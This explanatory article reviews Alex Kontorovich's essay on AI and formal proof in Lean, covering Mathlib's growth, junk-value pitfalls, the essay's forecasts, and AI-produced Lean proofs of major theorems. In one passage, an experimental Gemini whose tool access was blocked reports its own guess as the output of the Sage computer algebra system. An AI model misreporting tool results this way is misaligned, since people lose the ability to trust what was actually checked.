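# Alex Kontorovich's essay "The Shape of Math To Come": its forecasts about AI and formal proof, and how they have fared

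## What the essay is and what it predicts

"The Shape of Math To Come" is an essay by Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, on how artificial intelligence (AI) may change mathematical research. He wrote it in September 2025 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in October. Much of it concerns Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Kontorovich argues that mathematicians can rely on AI's proofs only if a program like Lean checks them, and that most mathematicians will end up writing their own proofs in Lean too. He also makes several forecasts specific enough to compare with later events.

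In *The Mathematician's Essay*, Skuse groups Kontorovich's piece with contemporary essays on AI by Jeremy Avigad, Yang-Hui He and Akshay Venkatesh, and suggests that they chose the form because the technology moves too fast for books. Kontorovich warned readers that his own text would be out of date almost at once. He is among the more cheerful of the group and hopes that machines will take over the mechanical work and leave room for human ideas, while Yang-Hui He thinks mathematicians may end up as "priests to oracles", explaining to everyone else what the machines have found.

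### The author and his interests

Kontorovich works in analytic number theory, which uses calculus and related tools to answer questions about whole numbers. His proofs run to scores of pages, and one wrong sign can ruin the result, so he has a practical reason to want a machine to check them. He received his PhD from Columbia in 2007, and the Institute for Advanced Study's profile page, *Alex Kontorovich*, lists formalized mathematics among his fields. His homepage lists a journal editorship and a seat on the scientific board of Quanta Magazine. He also plays saxophone and clarinet, according to Rutgers University's *Gifted Mathematician Develops Number Theories and Melodies*, which probably explains why the essay's title resembles that of Ornette Coleman's 1959 album *The Shape of Jazz to Come*.

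Kontorovich is closely involved with Lean. With Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, he leads a project to write the prime number theorem (which says roughly how many primes lie below a given number) and related results in Lean. He also sits on the advisory board of the Lean Focused Research Organization, or Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the program, as he discloses in the essay. Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026) counts him among the technology's "evangelists". His forecasts about the spread of Lean therefore deserve some extra caution, though his forecasts about which problems AI can solve have less to do with Lean's success.

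Kontorovich gave an early version of his argument in a June 2023 workshop lecture, published as *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (Kontorovich, 2023). He worked backwards from possible goals. He regarded AI that invents its own theories as distant science fiction. A nearer goal was a chatbot that takes a question in ordinary language, goes back and forth with Lean, and returns an answer with a certificate that the argument is valid. He thought the main obstacle was data, because AI systems trained on trillions of examples while the world's formal mathematics supplied perhaps 10 million, and people alone would never write enough to close the gap. By 2025 he still wanted far more formal mathematics, but now chiefly so that mathematicians could do their own research in it.

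### Language models, proof assistants and Lean

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a program that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. To produce an answer, the software picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training on enormous amounts of writing can make the probabilities good enough that the mathematics it produces is often correct, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this.

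A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a formal proof down to the axioms, the assumptions from which everything else follows. Someone first has to write the definitions, the statement and the proof in a language the software can process. This work, called formalization, can be slow because ordinary proofs leave out many details that a trained reader fills in without noticing. Lean is one of several proof assistants, along with Isabelle and Coq. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and its first official release came in June 2014, according to Lean FRO's history of the project.

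A theorem in Lean can be as short as this:

```lean
theorem sqrt2_irrational : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) := by
  sorry
```

The writer chooses the name that follows `theorem`. The statement, here that the square root of 2 is irrational (no fraction of whole numbers equals it), goes between the colon and `:=`. The proof belongs after `by`, but here the keyword `sorry` marks it as postponed. Lean then lets the writer use the theorem elsewhere, with a warning that its proof is missing. This lets mathematicians lay out a long argument as a chain of small claims and fill in the proofs in any order.

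To finish this one, the writer can replace `sorry` with `exact irrational_sqrt_two`, which cites a proof already in Lean's main library. Kontorovich also worked through the argument without that shortcut, with help from AI, and a standard textbook proof of about a paragraph became 140 lines of Lean. The Lean version has to include proofs of steps that the textbook leaves unexplained, such as why every whole number is either twice another or one more than twice another.

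Every object in Lean has a type, in the way that 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the object that the writer supplied and compares it with the statement. It follows fixed rules, which *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2020) describes as a version of an established logical system with two added axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice, and the other treats two statements as equal when each implies the other. If Lean accepts a complete proof with no `sorry` in it, a reader who trusts these rules and the code that applies them no longer needs to check the steps.

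The reader still needs to check the statement, because Lean cannot check whether a formal sentence means what its writer intended, and it will accept a correct proof of the wrong sentence. Klainerman (2026) makes a related point in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, warning against treating the label "Lean-verified" as the last word on an announced result, because people still have to understand what the theorem says and how it relates to earlier work.

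Mathlib is the shared, open-source library of mathematics in Lean, so new projects don't each have to define the real numbers again. It began in the summer of 2017, and by December 2019 the mathlib Community counted 140,000 lines from 73 contributors. It had about 2 million lines when Kontorovich wrote his essay. The early library was thin in the areas he needed. In 2019 its number theory folder held 1,394 lines, about 1% of the total, and its contributors called analysis a weaker point.

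### The Riemann Hypothesis

Kontorovich's most famous example of a hard problem is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Primes are whole numbers above 1, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers grow. There are 25 below 100 but only 16 between 1,000 and 1,100, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula for how quickly primes thin out on average, and the actual counts vary around that average.

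In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed how to describe that scatter with a single function, the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1 it is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The inputs that make the function zero determine how the primes scatter. Each zero contributes a wave whose frequency depends on the zero's imaginary part and whose strength depends on its real part. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find, and mathematicians call them trivial. Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part exactly 1/2. In Scientific American, Kontorovich compares this to an orchestra in which every instrument plays at the same volume.

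The hypothesis implies that Gauss's estimate (in its refined form) for the number of primes up to x is never off by more than a constant times √x · log x, so for a 20-digit x, roughly the first half of the estimate's digits are right. Hundreds of papers prove results assuming the hypothesis holds. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof. A proof came only in November 2026, with AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported it on November 20 under the cautious headline "A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis".

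Kontorovich had kept his distance from the problem. In Quanta Magazine's *How I Learned to Love and Fear the Riemann Hypothesis* (2021) he wrote that he had learned not to make it a focus of his research, because it was too hard to make progress. He did help to put it into Lean. In 2020 he and Brandon Gomes formalized a statement of the hypothesis, with no attempt at a proof. The project page at DIMACS REU, a research programme for undergraduates at Rutgers, gives the last step in an abbreviated form:

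```lean
riemann_hypothesis (s σpos)
  := dirichlet_eta s σpos = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here `dirichlet_eta` is a close relative of the zeta function, the alternating sum 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which converges whenever the real part of s is positive. `σpos` is the label for that condition, and `s.re` is the real part of s. The statement means that if the eta function is zero at s, then the real part of s is 1/2.

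This short form is false as a claim about every s with positive real part, because the eta function has extra zeros with real part exactly 1, such as s = 1 + 2πi/ln 2. These zeros have nothing to do with Riemann's conjecture, so a faithful version must also require that the real part be less than 1. Lean would accept either version as a definition, so it takes a person who knows the subject to notice the difference.

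### The argument in outline

Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that he used to redo complicated algebra by hand, up to five times, until he got the same answer twice; now software confirms it for him. He wants a program that tracks logic as computer algebra tracks symbols, so that in a long proof he always knows what he has established, what it depends on and where the gaps are. He does not think an LLM can do this alone, because small chances of error add up over thousands of steps. Lean could do it in principle, but he found that he could not even state most of his theorems there, since Mathlib lacked the concepts. The library would not catch up while new mathematics grew faster than it did (in his symbols, δ > ε). He therefore proposes using AI to translate known mathematics into Lean, a more modest job than discovering theorems. Several cooperating AI agents would share the work,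 and a mathematician would step in wherever that was quicker. He calls this "quasi-autoformalization". Once the library was large enough, mathematicians could do new research directly in Lean, with AI helping and Lean checking the work of both.

### The forecasts

The essay contains five forecasts that later events can test:

- Leading AI systems will stop entering the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026.
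- With sustained help from AI, Mathlib could be large enough for many core areas of mathematics in 5 to 10 years.
- Nearly all mathematicians will switch to formal work, without coercion, once it saves them time.
- AI will reveal that many open problems are easier than they looked.
- The Riemann Hypothesis will remain formidable even for sophisticated AI systems.

Some of the forecasts are easier to score than others. The Olympiad forecast has a date and a yes-or-no answer. The contest sets high-school students six problems over two days, and AI systems had reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold-medal standard in 2025. Kontorovich restated his reasoning in a July 2026 podcast recording, Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). He had predicted that AI would win no gold medals that summer because he expected that no company would bother to compete any more. A fair test therefore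 has to consider both whether companies competed and why.

The Mathlib forecast is for some time between late 2030 and late 2035, and it depends on AI doing a good share of the work. Growth up to December 2026 can show whether the library is on course, but not whether the forecast will prove right. The forecast about switching also depends on a condition, which Kontorovich states in terms of the "formalization factor", the time it takes to discover and formalize a result divided by the time it takes to discover it and write it up in ordinary prose. He guessed that the factor was perhaps 10 or perhaps 100 in 2025, and he expects the switch only after it falls below 1, so the forecast can't be tested unless that happens.

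Kontorovich doesn't estimate how many open problems will turn out to be easy, so readers have to judge by examples. He had seen experts misjudge difficulty as a graduate student, at a workshop on a promising method for studying gaps between primes. By the end of the week, the specialists agreed that it was basically impossible to push the method far enough to prove that some bounded gap occurs infinitely often. Yitang Zhang, who had not been there, found a way almost a decade later. In his Quanta Magazine piece, Kontorovich gives this story as a reason to stay away from meetings on how not to solve the Riemann Hypothesis.

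"Formidable" is also a vague word, and Kontorovich attaches no date to it. It is milder than his 2023 judgment that an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was distant science fiction. When Scientific American asked him about the state of the problem, he answered that "nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen".

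## Whether AI proofs can be trusted without machine checking

*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) argues that AI proofs need machine checking, but first gives the case that better AI could make it unnecessary. The main evidence is the International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs, not just answers. By Kontorovich's account, no AI system could earn any points there in 2023. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems working together came within a point of gold. Several systems claimed gold in 2025, and about half of them worked purely in ordinary language, without a proof assistant. If a system that struggles with 100 steps today can soon handle 1,000 and then 10,000, research mathematics may only require further improvement of the same kind. In a loose comparison with chess ratings, Kontorovich sees no obvious reason for AI that has reached the equivalent of 2300 to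 stop short of 2800, where he places the giants of mathematics.

### The Olympiad forecast

Kontorovich expected the leading AI systems to drop out by 2026 because, on this trend, the contest would soon be too easy to be worth entering. He allowed that open-source models might still compete. In 2025, only Google officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI tried the problems on its own and announced its score before Google did.

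Two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), reported full marks at the 2026 maths Olympiad, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. The companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded its solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The best AI scores a year earlier, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

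That July, Kontorovich recalled forecasting that AI would win no gold medals at all, and the two Chinese entries, from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, contradict that version. The essay's narrower forecast holds up better, because neither company makes the strongest models and Xiaohongshu, Chen reports, planned to release its model as open source, which is the exception Kontorovich had allowed. But the two companies were only the first to announce scores, so this judgment holds only if the larger laboratories stayed out.

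His reason for the forecast has held up well. He told Quanta Magazine that he could get perfect Olympiad scores from OpenAI's GPT 5.6 at the push of a button. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and NDTV reports that all four got a perfect 42. Xiaohongshu still called a perfect score extremely challenging, so the contest evidently still had some publicity value for a newcomer.

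### How errors compound

Kontorovich's doubts about unaided language models start from arithmetic. A long poem with one badly chosen word can still be moving, but one wrong step can ruin a proof. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a proof needs 1,000 steps. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004%.

This figure is very sensitive to the accuracy per step:

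| Accuracy per step | Chance that 1,000 steps are all right | Chance that 10,000 steps are all right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

At the end of the essay, Kontorovich repeats the argument with 99.99% accuracy per step and "thousands" of steps, and calls the results unreliable. That is fair for 10,000 steps, but with 2,000 the chance that every step is correct is still 82%, which many mathematicians would be happy with in a first draft.

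His stated assumption that errors at different steps are independent also matters. If a model got every step wrong in one proof out of 100 and every step right in the others, its accuracy per step would still be 99%, but 99% of its proofs would be correct. Real errors probably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme clustering, since a model that misunderstands a definition is likely to misuse it more than once.

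The calculation also leaves out self-correction. If a model rereads its draft and repairs 99 of every 100 wrong steps, its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.99%, and its chance of a correct 1,000-step proof rises from almost nothing to 90%. People check long calculations the same way. A model can also hand steps to more reliable software. When he asked Anthropic's Claude for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, it wrote a short Python program, ran it and reported the exact result. The arithmetic is a good reason to distrust a long proof that a model wrote in one pass, but it doesn't show that scaling will fail.

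### A hundred papers a day

In his stronger argument, Kontorovich grants that scaling works. He imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct and worthwhile and one contains a subtle error. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad paper, and checking a paper at the edge of research may not be much easier than writing it. He would spend his days confirming correct results and might still miss the error. He could take ideas from the papers, but he couldn't build on their theorems. He would much prefer a system that produced only 10 papers a year, each with a formally verified proof, as long as he could read the formal statements well enough to know that they meant what he wanted.

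Kontorovich accepts the objection that published papers also contain errors, quite possibly more than one paper in 100. But he answers that readers have learned to judge human papers by their exposition, their handling of edge cases and whether their claims fit with known results. Experts could therefore quickly recognise Yitang Zhang's proof about prime gaps as serious work, although few of them had heard of him. These signals no longer separate good papers from bad when one source produces 100 equally polished papers a day. Kontorovich quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, who worries that LLMs would readily "paper over any or all cracks in the argument". Buzzard feels less motivated to read such a paper because its text is generated to be plausible, whereas a human author at least believes the result.

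The worry about readers' time has proved realistic. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told the audience at a recording of Quanta Magazine's podcast that he expected more AI-written proofs in his inbox by the end of the session and would not check them.

Kontorovich overstates the case when he adds that even 99.999% accuracy would not help, because "a non-zero error rate creates an unusable tool". At that accuracy, the imagined system would produce one bad paper in 1,000 days. A mathematician who built a result on 20 of its papers would face about a 0.02% chance that at least one was wrong, compared with 18% at the original 99% accuracy. Most people's own mistakes would be a much bigger danger. Mathematicians already use a literature that contains errors, so they would presumably use one that contains fewer.

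A weaker version of his claim still holds, because someone has to establish that the accuracy is 99.999%. To be 95% confident that fewer than one paper in 100,000 is wrong, a checker would need to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen papers and find no errors. That is more than eight years of the system's output, and human referees can't check that many. Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Surprising theorems are more likely than routine ones to rest on a mistake, and they are the ones other people most want to use.

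Kontorovich pays little attention to having other AI systems read the papers, an option between human reading and formal proof. On November 20, 2026, Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and that another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). AI models can help people reject a paper quickly, but an LLM finding no problems doesn't give the certainty that Kontorovich wants.

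### What a formal proof leaves open

Even Kontorovich's preferred system depends on someone reading the formal statements correctly, and mistakes in them are easy to miss. When he tried AlphaProof, one of the two DeepMind systems from the 2024 Olympiad, it disproved an embarrassing number of his draft statements.

Many of the traps come from how Lean handles undefined expressions. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so 1/0 needs a value, and Mathlib sets it to 0. Mathematicians call this a junk value, because nobody should ever need to know it. The convention saves a lot of work. For example, the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds even when c is 0, so users can apply it without first proving that c isn't 0. Other rules still need the condition, such as a/b × b = a, which fails when b is 0 and a isn't.

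Now take the Archimedean property, a basic fact about the real numbers. For any positive number ε, however small, some natural number N is large enough that 1/N is smaller still. Kontorovich gives a natural-looking Lean version with a complete proof:

```lean
theorem ArchimedeanProperty :
    ∀ (ε : ℝ), ε > 0 → ∃ (N : ℕ), 1 / N < ε := by
  intro ε hε
  use 0
  simp_all
```

The line `intro ε hε` introduces an arbitrary ε and the assumption that it is positive. The next line sets N = 0. Since 1/0 is 0 in Mathlib, the claim becomes 0 < ε, which is the assumption, and `simp_all` finishes the proof. The proof is valid, but the theorem establishes nothing about large numbers. The statement should have required N to be positive.

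The problem appears when someone uses the theorem to show that the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … tends to 0. The proof requires 1/n ≤ 1/N whenever n ≥ N. With N = 0 and n = 5, this would mean 1/5 ≤ 0, so the proof fails.

His other example is the Riemann Hypothesis. At s = 1 the series for the zeta function becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so ζ(1) is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to assign it a value. If that value were 0, then s = 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the Riemann Hypothesis as usually stated would be trivially false. Kontorovich imagines an AI announcing a disproof that is far too long for anyone to read and ultimately relies on ζ(1) having been assigned the value 0.

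David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built the zeta function for Mathlib, traced what happens. The function has a formula of the form

ζ(s) = π^(s/2)/Γ(s/2) · [I(s) − 1/(1 − s) − 1/s],

where Γ extends the factorial to complex numbers and I(s) is an integral that stays finite for every s. At s = 1 the factor in front equals 1, the term 1/(1 − s) becomes 1/0 and so counts as 0, and 1/s is 1. The integral is about 0.02. Lean's ζ(1) is therefore about −0.98, and the usual statement is safe, though only by luck.

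### Whether wrong statements matter

Christian Szegedy, an early advocate of autoformalization (the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal code), thinks Kontorovich worries too much about wrong formal statements and definitions. He told Kontorovich that such errors don't matter, and asked whether he didn't believe in mathematics. Mathematicians have always corrected their definitions through use. They first studied open intervals on the real line, then extended the idea to balls in any space with a notion of distance, until Felix Hausdorff showed they could do without distance. Szegedy expects formal libraries to improve in the same way. People who build on a wrong statement will discover the problem and fix it, and a wrong statement that nobody builds on does no harm, so on this view mathematicians don't need to learn Lean.

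The Archimedean example supports him better than Kontorovich seems to allow. The faulty theorem did not make any false statement provable. Later users could rely only on what the theorem stated, which was too little, and they would have noticed when their own proofs failed. Inside Lean, a mistranslated theorem mostly causes inconvenience. The danger is to people who read the theorem's name in an announcement and never try to use the theorem.

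Kontorovich still feels personally responsible for every formal statement he puts his name to, whether he or a machine translated it. He supports his caution with a story that DeepMind visitors told at the Institute for Advanced Study. Mathematicians had asked an experimental version of Google's Gemini for the genus of a curve (loosely, the number of holes in the corresponding surface). Gemini wrote perfect code for Sage, a computer algebra system, and reported that the answer was one. The mathematicians knew it was two, and wondered if they had found a bug in Sage. But Sage had never run, because someone had accidentally left on a setting that blocked outside tools. Gemini had presented its own guess as Sage's output.

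The story is a good reason to rerun any check an AI reports, but it has little bearing on Szegedy's claim, which concerns statements that Lean has actually checked. A real run of Lean would also have accepted the faulty Archimedean property.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026 is a hard case for both views. He had found it with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Compounding errors are a serious concern at this length. If each line were an independent step with a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million.

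Buzzard had by chance published a guide to such cases eight days earlier. As Torres summarises it, the guide sets four tests for any Lean proof from an AI. The formal statement must mean the same as the ordinary one, the code must compile, the theorem it proves must be the one in that statement, and the proof must not depend on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that does the final check of each proof. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge's proof passed all four tests, and certified it as correct.

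The statement was the easiest to settle. Alpöge's code proves the version of the Riemann Hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted carefully, so no AI had to translate the statement. A reader has to understand only one short definition and the definition of the zeta function it relies on.

Compilation means running all the code through Lean without errors. Dozens of people did this within a day and obtained the same exported proof file. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check on university servers and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled. He ran the check with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, so the warning from the Gemini story applies. He also published his scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat the work, and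 several people had independently reached the same result.

A definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could have been changed so that the theorem kept its name but meant something else, so the match between statement and proof needs its own check. The Lean community therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, `comparator` and `con-leche`, compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical.

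Last, the Lean and Mathlib communities checked that the proof was valid. They ran the exported proof through Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. A false proof could get through only if all of them had a bug. Two of the checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The exported file contained no executable code, so malicious code hidden in Alpöge's library couldn't interfere. Rubinstein confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An unfinished step marked `sorry` would have appeared as an extra axiom. A second kernel, nanoda, then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on, again without errors.

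On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof, about 76,000 lines long, of the same statements. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, and all of them accepted it after five hours.

Szegedy's view fits the intermediate steps of this proof. Nobody had read the millions of lines between Mathlib and the final theorem, and some of the definitions in them may well not mean what their names suggest, but this does not affect whether the final theorem is true. Kontorovich's view fits the statement of the final theorem, where confidence depended on people having read it closely before anyone had proved it.

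A new theorem won't usually have a vetted statement already in Mathlib, or dozens of volunteers ready to compile it overnight. OpenAI released 377 results at once in October 2026, not far from Kontorovich's 100 papers a day. When Buzzard wrote his guide, nobody had yet run the last two tests on many of them. A Lean proof can also fail to support the paper that comes with it. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not match the written one. A reader who wants to rely on the written argument still has to check it separately.

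## Whether formal libraries can catch up with new mathematics

Mathlib already contained a carefully vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but it lacked the concepts behind most of Kontorovich's own theorems. Other fields had similar gaps. Yang-Hui He (2026) reports in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that in January 2026 Mathlib had perfectoid spaces, a recent and very abstract invention, but nobody had yet added the Bessel function, which physicists use constantly. Kontorovich worries that such gaps will never close, because new mathematics appears faster than people can formalize the old.

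### What δ > ε means

Let M be the size of the mathematical literature today and L the size of the formal library, in the same units. If they grow exponentially at rates δ and ε, their sizes after t years are M·e^(δt) and L·e^(εt), and the formalized share of mathematics is

(L/M) · e^((ε−δ)t).

When δ is larger than ε, the share shrinks towards zero even though the library keeps growing. When ε is larger, the library catches up after ln(M/L)/(ε − δ) years. The figures below are invented, for a library that starts with 1% of the literature:

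| Growth of literature (δ) | Growth of library (ε) | Years to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 30% | 18 |
| 4% | 100% | 5 |
| 50% | 100% | 9 |
| 4% | 4% | never |

The library's starting point affects the catch-up time much less than the gap between the two growth rates does. A library that starts with 0.1% takes only 50% longer to catch up. AI can raise both rates, since it writes new mathematics as well as formalizing the old. If δ, the growth rate of mathematics, rises to 50%, catching up takes 9 years instead of 5.

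Kontorovich hopes that AI will first bring ε level with δ, and that ε will pull ahead once Mathlib is comprehensive enough. But while the rates are equal, a library with 1% of mathematics stays at 1%. It still grows in absolute terms, so it could eventually cover the standard material that most research starts from. The plan makes sense only if "comprehensive" means covering that material.

Kontorovich measures neither rate, and the available line counts suggest that the inequality was backwards. Mathlib grew from 140,000 lines in December 2019 to about 2 million in September 2025, doubling about every 18 months on average. The literature surely grew far more slowly than that before AI began to write papers. Lines of code are a crude measure of mathematics, but the gap is large.

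His impression is still easy to understand, because someone watching the backlog of unformalized mathematics would think the library was falling behind. With δ at 4% and ε at 30%, the library's share rises from the start, but the backlog also grows for the first 10 years, since 4% of a huge literature is more than 30% of a small library.

The average may also hide a slowdown. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes Mathlib's growth as linear and blames strict human review. A library that adds the same number of lines every year has a falling ε. Mathlib grew by an average of about 320,000 lines a year from 2019 to 2025, which is 16% of 2 million lines but only 3% of 10 million. If Ilin is right, δ will eventually exceed ε even if it didn't in 2025.

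A more basic objection is that researchers only need the library to cover the definitions and results their own theorems depend on. If Mathlib already has half of what a field relies on, growth rates of 4% and 30% close the gap in under three years. Research relies on recent papers as well as textbooks, so the problem doesn't disappear, but the overall rates matter much less than how quickly someone can formalize the missing material a particular theorem needs.

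### Quasi-autoformalization

Kontorovich proposes speeding this up by dividing the work among four AI agents. He illustrates the idea with a textbook proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 = m/n, where m and n are whole numbers that are not both even. Then m² = 2n², so m² is even, and therefore m is even. That makes m² divisible by 4, so n² is even and n is even too, which contradicts the choice of m and n.

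The first agent, the Decomposer, breaks the proof into steps small enough to formalize. Claude, playing this part, split it into 11 small lemmas. The Translator then turns them into Lean statements with the proofs postponed. Two of them look like this:

```lean
have lemma5 : ∀ k : ℤ, Even (k^2) → Even k := by sorry
have lemma6 : ∀ k : ℤ, Even k → 4 ∣ k^2 := by sorry
```

The keyword `have` introduces an intermediate claim, `∀ k : ℤ` means "for every integer k", and `4 ∣ k^2` means that 4 divides k².

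The Solver tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. The textbook doesn't explain why m and n can't both be even, so the Lean proof settles this using the fact that Mathlib stores every fraction in lowest terms. Kontorovich gave the Solver some help in this example.

The Conductor decides what to do when something fails. It can request smaller steps from the Decomposer or a better statement from the Translator, or search Mathlib for an existing proof. Here a search would have found the theorem, and one citation would have replaced all 140 lines. A mathematician can make these decisions instead of the Conductor.

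Kontorovich first drew this scheme in May 2025, the day after he tried AlphaProof with Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders at Google DeepMind. They gave it unfinished pieces of the prime number theorem project. One was the claim that |ζ(s)| is at least 1 whenever s is close enough to 1 but not equal to it. Mathematicians see this at once, because (s − 1)·ζ(s) tends to 1 as s tends to 1, so ζ(s) behaves like 1/(s − 1) near that point. Mathlib already had that limit as a theorem, but proving the claim from it in Lean still takes a long chain of steps. AlphaProof found a proof, although it had trained only on Olympiad problems, which don't involve limits or complex analysis. Even experts could barely follow the proof, but Kontorovich didn't mind, because he already knew why the claim was true and wasn't planning to submit the code to Mathlib.

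AlphaProof also helped Kontorovich by refuting faulty drafts of his statements. It searches for a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, a feature DeepMind built for Olympiad problems that ask for an answer. For those problems, a language model suggests about 100 answers, and AlphaProof quickly rules out about 98. When it refuted one of Kontorovich's statements, he could usually see which assumption he had left out, add it and try again. He doesn't report how many goals AlphaProof closed or failed to close, so the trial is encouraging but provides little evidence about reliability.

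Later work supports the idea of dividing the job. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with four agents and a coordinating program. One agent only compares the formal target statements with the originals, before the others start proving. Without human help, the system formalized seven theorems from two recent papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős. A commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours.

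### What AI has formalized since

The biggest formalizations have come from companies. In September 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its AI agent, Gauss, had formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem, with a bound on the error. Szegedy led the team behind Gauss. The mathematician Jared Lichtman acted as Decomposer, and Gauss did the translating and proving. The code ran to 25,000 lines, according to Math, Inc. (2026).

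Gauss next worked on sphere packing. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions is to centre them on a grid called the E₈ lattice, where they fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. She and Sidharth Hariharan began a project to formalize the proof in March 2024. In February 2026 Gauss finished it in five days, when the team had expected to need another six months, and took the code from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, as Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) recount in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. Gauss relied heavily on the definitions and the detailed plan that people had already written. For the 24-dimensional case, Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the published paper, although it could also build on the eight-dimensional result. That work took two weeks and added roughly 130,000 lines.

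The Fermat project was much larger. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof, which Claude had written largely on its own in 11 days. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, who has £1 million to formalize the theorem over five years, compiled the code and confirmed in a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the proof checks out. The code has more than 13.4 million lines, over six times as many as all of Mathlib had when Kontorovich wrote his essay.

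Buzzard thinks the work tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem, because almost all of them already trusted the proof. The speed excites him. If AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, he expects it to formalize new research as it appears. The work also strengthens the objection to δ > ε, because Claude itself built the parts of the underlying theory that Mathlib lacked. That may not yet be possible in every field. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that his company could not formalize proofs in many areas because Lean still lacked the building blocks.

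### From accepted code to a usable library

These projects raise ε only if other people can build on the code, and much of it is hard to reuse. Hariharan and his co-authors found that Gauss wrote some proofs hundreds of lines long, gave separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and proved special cases of theorems that Mathlib already had. Cutting the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it.

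According to the Lean community website, Math, Inc. filled 30 gaps for the team in 2025, including an integral they had struggled with for months, and then went quiet for more than two months while it worked on the rest. Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon, writes in *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) that the bare formalization is "close to worthless", since nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team had hoped instead to understand the proof better and to build a library for later work. Similarly, Buzzard still has to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and write a guide to help people explore the modern proof, which differs from the 1990s version that Claude formalized.

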